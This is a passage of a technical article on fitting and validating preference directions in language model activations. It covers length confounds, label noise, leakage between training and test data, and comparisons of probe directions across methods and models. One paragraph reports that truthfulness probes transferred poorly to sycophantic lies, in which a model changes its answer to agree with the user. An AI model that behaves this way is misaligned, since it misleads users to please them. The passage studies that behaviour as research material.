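Its variance is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, and its correlation with length is 0.3/√1.09, or about 0.29. The labels no longer favour length, but a longer reply shifts the activation along u_l, and part of that shift lies along u_q.

PCA does worse on the same balanced data. Quality and length vary about equally, so the direction of greatest variation, which PCA picks, lies roughly halfway between the quality direction u_q and the length direction u_l. Scores along it correlate at about 0.7 with both quality and length.

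Something similar may happen in trained reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with reply length, although its training data contained no explicit preference for length. Overlapping directions could explain this, but so could a subtler association between length and the labels, or better content in the longer test replies.

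### Using the covariance of the activations

With the same cosine of 0.3, a slightly different direction removes the leak:

w = u_q − 0.3·u_l

The dot product of w with u_l is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and its dot product with u_q is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The score w·h is therefore 0.91q plus noise, with no contribution from length.

Developers can find this direction without measuring length. They need the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which records how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. They then compute

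w = Σ⁻¹v

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, as linear discriminant analysis does, favours directions that separate the two groups and contain little other variation. In balanced data, variation in length makes scores along u_q noisier without helping to separate chosen from rejected replies, so the multiplication tilts the direction away from u_l. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups, so logistic regression can also correct for the overlap between u_q and u_l.

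The correction works well only when noise is low. If the noise has variance σ² in every dimension, the weight on length divided by the weight on quality is 0.3σ²/(0.91 + σ²), which gives these correlations for the part of the score that is not noise:

| Noise variance in each dimension | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.27 |

Tilting the preference direction away from u_l also reduces its weight on quality. When noise is high, losing that weight hurts the separation between groups more than a little interference from length does, so the calculation leaves most of the interference in.

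A small dataset has the same effect. The covariance matrix of an activation with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred pairs. The usual solution is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ, which affects the direction exactly as extra noise would. A probe fitted to few labels will therefore tend to keep much of the leak.

Using the covariance does not correct biased labels either. With almost no noise and the original data, where chosen replies were also longer, Σ⁻¹v gives a score proportional to 0.4q + 0.3l. This score again correlates 0.8 with quality and 0.6 with length, whatever the angle between u_q and u_l. A developer who wants to exclude length therefore needs both balanced data and a method that accounts for overlapping directions.

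The best direction for measuring quality also differs from the best direction for changing it. Adding u_q to an activation raises q and leaves l unchanged, whereas adding w raises q by 1 and lowers l by 0.3. Marks and Tegmark therefore distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the one that best separates the classes.

### Evidence that activations encode length

The derivation assumes that activations contain a length direction. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe can predict the length of a response before the model writes any of it. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and took activations at the last token of the prompt, from all layers at once. On ordinary language tasks, the probe's average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length.

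With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe was off by 42.3 tokens on average, against 58.7 for the constant guess. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary was off by 50.5, so those features alone were enough for about half of the improvement. No predictor could have been perfect, because the model's answers to the same prompt varied in length by roughly 30 to 35 tokens between attempts.

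A second probe estimated, at each token of the response, how many tokens remained. Its error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for a constant guess. When separate probes were fitted to each layer of Qwen3-4B, the error fell through the middle of the network and levelled off in the upper third. Preference probes also do well in those upper layers, so choosing a different layer is unlikely to stop a preference probe from picking up length.

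These probes predict how much more the model will write, whereas a preference score usually applies to a finished reply. The two are related when the score uses averaged activations. In a reply of T tokens, the number remaining falls from T − 1 to 0, so it averages (T − 1)/2, which is 49.5 for a 100-token reply and 149.5 for a 300-token reply. A linear probe gives the same result whether it is applied to the averaged activation or to each token's activation with the predictions then averaged. If activations encode the number of tokens remaining, their average should therefore encode the reply's length, at least for text that the model wrote itself.

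At the last token no tokens remain, so this argument doesn't apply, but the activation may contain a count of the tokens so far, which at that point equals the reply's length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, predicted this count while models summarised sentences. Attention outputs in the second layer of Llama-2-7B explained 95 to 99% of the count's variance. They used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, so a projection score might pick up less of this information.

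The most direct evidence comes from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues (2026) built a length direction for several of them. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this direction was the difference between the mean final-layer activations for long and short replies to the same prompts. In an older reward model based on DeBERTa, removing the direction reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. A simple linear method had therefore found a direction that accounted for most of that model's dependence on length.

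A length direction can also pick up features other than length. Merzouk and colleagues trained some of their probes on prompts that asked a model to count up or down to a given number, which fixed the length of the response. On other datasets, these probes beat a constant guess in only 2 of 28 tests, compared with 29 of 44 for probes trained on ordinary language tasks. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on counting can use any direction correlated with the number in the prompt, even one unrelated to length in other datasets. A developer who wants to subtract length from a preference score therefore has to check that the length direction predicts the length of the replies being scored.

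## Test errors and label noise

Evidence for a preference direction usually starts with its accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. A mistake in the test can make this number too high or too low. Even a correct number is hard to interpret, because the people who label the pairs often disagree.

### How 95% became 65%

In the third version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (November 2026), Jan Kirin explains why the main results of the first were wrong. Kirin used pairs of replies from HH-RLHF to study Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Version 1 reported that a small neural network, the evaluator, picked the human-preferred reply in 95.2% of pairs, and that a linear probe did so in 84.5%. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

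The evaluator reads both replies and outputs a number, which is positive if it picks the first. Version 1 trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the chosen reply always first. When Kirin repeated that test, the evaluator got 94.9% of pairs right. With the order swapped, it got 19.2% right. In 75.8% of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

The evaluator's scores contained an offset in favour of the first reply, which averaged 1.26. Suppose that its assessment of the content alone favours the rejected reply by 0.5. With the chosen reply first, the total is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which version 1 would have counted as correct. With the rejected reply first, the total is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, so the evaluator picks the rejected reply. Scoring each pair in both orders removes the offset:

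content = ½[s(chosen, rejected) − s(rejected, chosen)]

In the example this gives ½(0.76 − 1.76) = −0.5. Across the 8,552 test pairs, it was positive 64.7% of the time.

Version 1's check for order could not detect the offset, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, which seemed to show that the evaluator was responding to content. The offset also made accuracy seem to peak at 95.2% after the second pass through the data and fall to 62.4% after the fifth, and version 1 credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training near the peak. When the pairs were scored in both orders, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3%, which showed that only the offset had peaked and then disappeared.

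The linear probe's 84.5% accuracy came from leakage between the training and test data. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference Δ with a positive label and its mirror image −Δ with a negative one. Version 1 split the rows at random, so some pairs had one row in the training data and the other in the test data. A linear probe without a constant term gives −Δ the opposite score to Δ, so a probe that has fitted one row in training also gets the other right in the test. With both rows of every pair on the same side of the split, accuracy was 61.5%.

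Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. Another of version 1's probes labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, and it was right only 21.75% of the time, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe had learned to associate those conversations with the wrong label for the test reply. When the data was split by pair, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. Counting the pairs that appear on both sides of the split can reveal this leakage, and the count should be zero.

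Version 2 fixed the leak but understated the linear probe's accuracy, reporting 56.5%. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share a conversation and differ only in the final reply, and version 2 kept only the first 384 tokens. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, this cut off everything that differed, and another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave both texts in these pairs the same score, and version 2 counted every tie as an error. Giving ties half credit raises the accuracy to 60.6%. Kirin now also keeps the end of each text instead of the beginning, and counts how many inputs are identical.

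The corrected linear probe still did better than baselines that used only reply length, the size of the activation vectors, or both. Those baselines were right 51.8% to 52.9% of the time. As Kirin points out, beating them does not measure how much the probe relies on length. For example, if people prefer longer recipes but shorter greetings, always picking the longer reply could do no better than chance. A probe could still use length if the activations encode it differently in recipes and greetings.

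### Accuracy on arbitrary labels

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn meaningless labels, so its accuracy on real labels may reflect the probe more than the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure this. Their probes identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag.

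A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The latter's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain more grammatical information than a linear probe can find.

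*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that activations contain no information about a random task. An activation usually reveals which word it came from, so a probe can fairly easily read a random tag assigned to each word. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations identify words clearly rather than that the probe is too powerful.

Preference pairs need a different control, because most texts occur only once. If the chosen reply in each pair is picked at random, a probe can't learn anything that helps with new pairs, so it should score 50% on them. A higher score means the test is faulty. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a control of this kind for probes that track the parity of a sequence. Those probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled labels, and nearly 100% with the real ones.

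Random labels would have exposed the fault in Kirin's first test, which was that the evaluator usually picked whichever reply came first. It picked the first reply 94.9% of the time when people had chosen that reply and 80.8% of the time when they had not. If the "chosen" reply had been selected at random and then shown first, the evaluator would still have scored about 88%, the average of the two rates.

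Shuffling labels within groups of similar examples is a stricter control than shuffling them across the whole dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers shuffled labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but broke any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls. A developer could also shuffle preference labels among pairs with similar differences in length.

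### How far disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that each rater matches the majority preference with probability a, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree if both match the majority or both miss it, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

and therefore

a = ½[1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

If raters agree 63% of the time, the probability a that a single label matches the majority preference is about 0.755. Even a perfect measure of the majority preference would then match only about 75.5% of single labels, so an accuracy of 95.2% should have looked impossible.

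*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, reports 63% agreement between the dataset's crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic, which collected the data. People sometimes misquote this figure as the rate at which crowdworkers agree with one another. Crowdworkers and researchers may not be equally accurate. If the researchers matched the majority 90% of the time, crowdworkers would have to match it only about 66% of the time to produce 63% agreement, and the ceiling on accuracy would be 66%. The comparison also covered only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

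Other studies report quite different rates. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers independently judged 200 new comparisons from a model trained on HH-RLHF and agreed on 78.0%. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) gave either one overall judgement or separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement separately for contractors who supplied its training labels and for contractors who did not. The table shows the formula's ceiling for each group.

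| Raters | Agreement | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one overall judgement | 61.65% | 74% |
| Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% | 79% |
| Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 81% |
| Contractors who supplied training labels | 72.6% | 84% |
| Contractors who did not | 77.3% | 87% |
| Two researchers, new replies | 78.0% | 87% |

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement, perhaps because people who give one overall judgement differ in how they weigh the two. A vague definition of preference therefore reduces accuracy.

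The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labellers and the difficulty of the comparison. Suppose raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters would then agree 75% of the time on average, and the formula would give a ceiling of 85%. A perfect measure would match a rater's choice on all of the first half and on half of the second, or 75% overall. With independent raters, the true ceiling always lies between the agreement rate and the formula's value, inclusive.

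If crowdworkers agreed with one another as often as they agreed with the researchers, the accuracy ceiling for HH-RLHF would be between 63% and 75.5%. The lower end is probably too low, because Anthropic's reward model matched the crowdworkers' labels more often than Anthropic's researchers did, and it was several points more accurate on the full test set than on the 320 examples used for that comparison. Kirin's probe, at 61.5%, is therefore probably some way below the ceiling.

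More raters per pair helps, but a small panel can make agreement look higher than it is. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of image preferences, five professional designers compared each pair. On overall aesthetic preference, an average of 74.4% of them sided with the majority. But five people tossing coins would average about 69%, because each vote helps decide the majority. The correlation between the designers' rankings implies that two designers agreed on a pair about 58% of the time, which puts the ceiling at 70% or less.

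With several labels per pair, researchers can also estimate how accurate each rater is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate the true preferences from the labels, then estimate how often each rater matches them, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 chooses A and two with an accuracy of 0.6 choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the evidence for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A is the better choice with probability 0.8, although most raters chose B. However, a rater with unusual but consistent tastes looks inaccurate under this method. The method also can't be applied to HH-RLHF as released, because each pair has only one label.

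Software can flag suspicious labels without more raters, but it may overestimate the number of errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used the program Cleanlab to flag 38.97% of HH-RLHF's labels as possible errors. If that many labels were wrong at random, two raters would agree only about 52% of the time, well below measured rates. Many of the flagged labels are probably correct but hard to predict.

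These calculations all assume that raters' errors are independent, but there is evidence that they aren't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that inconsistent answers were biased in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. If raters share a bias, such as trusting a confident tone, they will agree more often and the formula will overstate how well they judge what the developer cares about.

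### Correcting for noise

If errors are random, a developer can estimate how often a probe matches the majority preference rather than single labels. If a single label matches the majority with probability a, a probe that matches the majority with probability p matches single labels with probability pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). This equals 0.615 for Kirin's linear probe, so p is about 0.73 if a is 0.755, but only about 0.66 if a is 0.87, as the agreement between the two researchers implies. Because assuming noisier labels raises the corrected accuracy, a developer needs a good estimate of agreement before making the correction.

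When people give ratings instead of choices, the equivalent is Spearman's correction for attenuation, which dates from 1904. Random errors weaken correlations, and the formula estimates what the correlation between a score X and a rating Y would be without them:

r_true = r_observed / √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

Here ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities, the share of the variance in each measure that is not noise. If a direction's scores have a reliability of 0.9, people's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.40/√(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.60.

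Averaging ratings from several raters reduces the label noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of K raters has a reliability of Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one rater. Four raters who each have a reliability of 0.5 have a combined reliability of 0.8, so the observed correlation in the example should rise from 0.40 to about 0.51. Collecting more ratings also tests the correction, because if the observed correlation does not rise as predicted, one of the correction's assumptions is wrong.

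The correction works badly when reliability is low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a model to classify, each averaged over two training runs. In 70 of 100 image classes, it returned impossible correlations, above 1 in magnitude, because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero and dividing by them inflated the results. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their confidence intervals. In a simulation with 500 items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 without correction to 0.048.

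Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If human ratings and a direction's scores are both too high for long replies, this shared error raises the observed correlation, and correcting for unreliability raises it further. The correction doesn't separate agreement due to preference from agreement due to a confound such as length.

### How many pairs make a direction stable

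One way to test the reliability of a projection score is to refit the direction on a different sample of pairs and check whether it gives similar scores. This is more demanding than scoring the same text twice with the same direction, which gives almost exactly the same number.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs are needed to fit a stable direction for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, none of them human preference. Braun fitted difference-of-means directions to small samples and compared each with a direction fitted to 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine between the two was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement. If each pair's difference is a common vector plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.95 implies a cosine of only about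 0.86 between directions fitted to two separate samples of 150 pairs.

Finding a direction for human preference probably takes many more pairs, partly because the labels are noisier. If 24.5% of labels are wrong at random, the average difference shrinks to 51% of its length while the noise around it stays about the same, so an equally stable direction takes roughly 3.8 times as many pairs (1/0.51²). Given enough pairs, random errors do little harm to the direction. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, swapped the labels in part of a set of 800 pairs and found that the difference of means became much shorter but hardly changed its angle. Steering got noticeably weaker when they swapped more than about 20%, but a ranking would barely change, because scoring uses a direction of length 1.

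A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the stability of its direction. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split a dataset into two halves with no shared topics, fitted a sentiment direction to each half, and measured the cosine between the two directions. In English the average cosine was between 0.737 and 0.870, depending on the model. For Yoruba texts in one version of Gemma 4 it was only 0.101, yet a probe on the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. The halves had only 28 and 32 pairs, so directions fitted to larger samples might agree better. Difference-of-means directions were more stable than logistic regression directions in all 23 comparisons. Logistic regression can correct for overlap between features, but with few pairs this correction may make its directions less stable.

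The stability of a direction also depends on the layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that directions for moral concepts, when refitted to resampled data, had an average cosine similarity with the original directions of 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in later ones.

Two different directions can still give similar scores. Suppose that activations have three independent coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and that two samples yield the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). The cosine between the directions is only 0.25, but their scores correlate at about 0.97 because both give the same weight to the coordinate that varies most. The correlation between scores on new replies is therefore worth checking as well as the cosine.

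If that dominant coordinate is length, both directions will reliably measure length. Said and colleagues found such a case in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. When they chose the layer purely for stability, the sentiment directions from the two halves of the Yoruba data had a cosine of 0.943, but the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.997 with one that separated long messages from short ones.

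## Do independent routes to the direction agree?

A direction that comes out the same on every sample of pairs may still measure reply length rather than preference. A stricter test is to find the direction by another route, such as a different dataset or model, and check whether the two directions give similar scores to the same new replies. This tests convergent validity, but it reveals little unless the two routes are likely to produce different errors.

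The simplified model of quality and length shows why. Raters who favoured long replies produced a direction with the score 0.8q + 0.6l, where q is a reply's quality and l its length. Another probe fitted to the same pairs would give almost the same score, so the two would correlate at nearly 1, even though each correlates at 0.6 with length. If a second group of raters favoured short replies just as strongly, their score would be 0.8q − 0.6l, which correlates with the first group's score at only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The low correlation is more useful than the high one because it shows that something besides quality affects the scores. Averaging the two groups' scores cancels length and leaves 0.8q.

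The table lists ways to vary the route, roughly from least to most independent.

| What changes | What the two directions still share |
|---|---|
| Fitting method | Pairs, raters, model and layer |
| Layer or token | Pairs, raters and model |
| Wording of the replies, with the same labels | Content, raters and model |
| Sample of pairs from one dataset | Raters, kinds of prompt and model |
| Model | Pairs and raters |
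| Dataset, with new prompts and raters | Model, and any shortcuts common to both groups of raters |
| Dataset and model | Shortcuts common to both groups of raters |

### Why cosine similarity misleads

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine, but directions with a low cosine can still give similar scores, as the example with three coordinates showed. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations being scored, the scores along d₁ and d₂ have the correlation

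r = d₁ᵀΣd₂ / √(d₁ᵀΣd₁ · d₂ᵀΣd₂)

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the directions are d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (0.6, −0.8). Their cosine is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the directions seem to disagree. But their scores have a covariance of 36 − 0.64 = 35.36 and each has a variance of 36 + 0.64 = 36.64, so the scores correlate at about 0.97. Cosine can also overstate agreement. If the variances are 1 and 100 instead, the directions (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) have a cosine of 0.96, but their scores correlate at only 0.32.

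Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on truthfulness probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They fitted each probe to one kind of true and false statement and tested it on the other kinds. The score correlation explained 98% of the variance in how well the probes transferred, while the cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100, so most of the probe components the cosine compares had little effect on the scores.

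The fitting procedure can also produce low cosines. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain in *Pretty Linear Liars* that ordinary regression gives each independent coordinate a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A coordinate that hardly varies can therefore get a large weight from an accidental covariance. With 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1/(0.01 × √8000), or 1.1, with a random sign. Suppose a relevant coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 0.5. Two samples might then give the weights (0.5, 1.1) and (0.5, −1.1), which have a cosine of −0.66 although their scores correlate above 0.99. A penalty on large weights shrinks the irrelevant ones and makes the cosine more meaningful.

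Differences in scale cause a similar problem when researchers compare models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), raw cosines between two models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the cosines. The researchers therefore divided both models' activations by the same standard deviations before comparing directions.

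Score correlations can mislead too, because a single dominant coordinate makes the scores from almost any two directions correlate strongly. With variances of 100 and 1, most pairs of random directions give scores that correlate above 0.9 in magnitude. A developer should therefore check how strongly scores from random directions correlate on the same replies. Repeating the comparison on replies of similar length also helps. If the dominant coordinate in the first example is length, and its variance falls to 1 among such replies, the correlation between the two scores falls from 0.97 to −0.28.

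### Different fitting methods

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) compares three fitting methods on the same data. The data cover conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's message, such as when one requires JSON and the other plain prose. The methods use Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model will follow. A baseline uses only surface features: which instructions conflict, how each is phrased, and which one came from the developer.

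| Method | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surface features only | 0.80 |
| Difference of means | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |
| Difference of means with covariance correction | 0.97 |

The directions had low cosine similarity. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the two versions of the difference of means, 0.069 between the uncorrected version and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected version and logistic regression. Accuracy fell to about 0.50 with shuffled labels, so the probes had learned something about the labels. But the difference of means barely beat the baseline, and it may have mostly learned which instructions the model tends to follow. The study is therefore stronger evidence for two methods finding useful directions than for all three doing so.

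The methods may have found the same signal despite the low cosines. The corrected direction is w = Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each class. If Σ has variances of 100 and 1 and v = (10, 1), then w = (0.1, 1), and the cosine between v and w is only 0.20. Multiplying w by Σ gives back v. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use this relationship, taken from brain imaging, to distinguish the weights that detect a signal from the pattern the signal produces in the activations. Comparing one method's weights with another method's pattern can therefore give a cosine near zero even when both reflect the same signal. Correlating the methods' scores avoids this problem.

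Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether probes transferred between categories of instruction, a more informative test than changing the fitting method. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes had an average accuracy of 0.68 within the category they were fitted to and 0.50, or chance, on other categories. On gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. The high overall accuracy probably came from combining several narrow patterns. A preference probe fitted to a mixture of recipes, code and medical advice could also combine patterns specific to each subject, and testing it on more of the same mixture would not reveal this.

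### Different vectors with the same effect on outputs

Researchers sometimes try to show that two directions represent the same thing by steering with both. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such tests cannot single out one direction. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each coordinate. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

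J(v + v₀) = Jv

The proposition states that infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) or (−1, 2) raises the sum by 1, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.45. The result holds only where the linear approximation does, and only if J has directions that don't affect the output.

To test it, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including politeness and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared difference-of-means directions with PCA directions. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

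The experiments support the proposition less strongly than these numbers suggest. On Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction moved the output scores about as far as the steering vector did (62.8 against 67.6 for sentiment), so these directions did change the output, but in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure. Two vectors can also produce similar trait scores because neither changes the trait much. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of directions with no effect on outputs from how activations varied over 200 prompts, but 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, so most of the space would have shown no variation in any case. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

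Even so, the proposition matters for preference scores because two vectors that steer identically can score replies differently. For example, a reply with the activation (3, 0) has a dot product of 3 with (1, 0) and −3 with (−1, 2). Scores don't identify a unique direction either, because adding to a direction a vector along which the tested replies don't vary leaves every difference between their scores unchanged. The data therefore support a claim about scores on replies like those tested, but two directions that agree on those replies may disagree on replies that vary in new ways.

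### Detecting a value and expressing it

A direction can come from text that a model reads or from how its activations change when it writes. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) compared these routes in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, using 1,255 climate questions and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. They fitted probes to detect which values a question involved. They also derived directions from generation, for example by subtracting Llama-3.1-8B's average activation under a neutral prompt from its average under a prompt to adopt a persona with a particular value.

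Two probe methods fitted to the same labels agreed well, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.84. Probes and generation-derived directions for the same value had cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. Pairs of random directions in a space of this dimension have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, and 95% fall below 0.031. Six of the twelve comparisons were above 0.031, so the two kinds of direction overlapped slightly.

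Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer towards it. But the two routes may have measured different things, since a question can involve social justice without taking a position on it, whereas the persona prompts made the model emphasise a value in its answers. The conclusion about steering is also too strong. In a smaller Llama model, probe directions increased emphasis on the intended value over other values by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the persona directions before the researchers corrected for overlap between values.

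The cosines between persona directions for different values were 0.58 to 0.80, far higher than the cosines between persona directions and probes for the same value. The method used to find a direction therefore affected it more than the value it was meant to represent. Psychologists developed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this problem. A direction made by prompting a model to write replies that people will like could agree with other prompt-derived directions because they all share an enthusiastic style.

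### New datasets and new models

To test convergence, a developer has to fit a direction to one dataset and use it unchanged on another. Galatolo and Beloucif instead fitted a new probe to each dataset, so good accuracy on both would not show that the same direction works for both. They found that accuracy depended mainly on the dataset. Their probes reached about 75 to 80% on Nectar and 60 to 63% on UltraFeedback, both of which GPT-4 labelled.

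An easier version holds out one topic at a time. Gilg and colleagues, who studied models' own preferences rather than people's, divided their tasks into 14 topics and tested each topic with a probe fitted to the other 13. The correlation between predictions and the model's choices fell from 0.87 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 for Qwen. These small drops mean the probes did not depend mainly on learning which topics the model liked. The probes also did better than probes fitted to a separate model's text embeddings, so the content of the tasks did not fully explain the predictions.

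Poor transfer is harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted to ordinary kinds of true and false statement transferred well to one another but almost failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. There, a true example outscored a false one only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. But a probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction existed that the individual probes had missed. If directions fitted to HH-RLHF and PRISM disagree, the developer should therefore fit one direction to both and test it on a third dataset, because a joint probe might succeed on the first two by combining a different shortcut for each.

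Directions in different models can't be compared by cosine at all if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker solve this by fitting a linear map between models on neutral text. If h_A ≈ Mh_B + b, where M is a matrix and b a constant vector, then

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b

so the probe w from model A becomes Mᵀw in model B. For truthfulness and sentiment, probes moved between versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma kept 81 to 91% of the target model's own performance above chance. If a model's own probe ranked 90% of pairs of positive and negative examples correctly, for instance, a transferred probe that kept 85% of the advantage over chance would rank 84% correctly.

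This is good evidence that the models have similar representations of what separates the labelled texts. It would not validate a preference direction, because both models could be representing length rather than preference. To test a preference direction, a developer can fit a probe in each model without the map, using a different dataset for each, and correlate the probes' scores on the same replies.

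### Evidence from reward models

Huo and colleagues tested what information besides the reward can be read from reward models' activations. They froze each model and fitted linear classifiers for six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier version of the test, which had two classes per property, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its advantage was 10.5 points for harmlessness but only 3.1 for verbosity.

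Some of these accuracies are probably less impressive than they look. Five quite different reward models scored 82.1 or 82.2% on verbosity, and five scored 90.9% on complexity. These matches suggest that the classifiers sometimes just predicted the most common label, and comparing them with that strategy would help check this. High accuracy also doesn't show that the reward depends on a property. The reward head uses only one direction, and a classifier can detect verbosity along another direction at right angles to it. Correlating each property's score with the reward would test this more directly.

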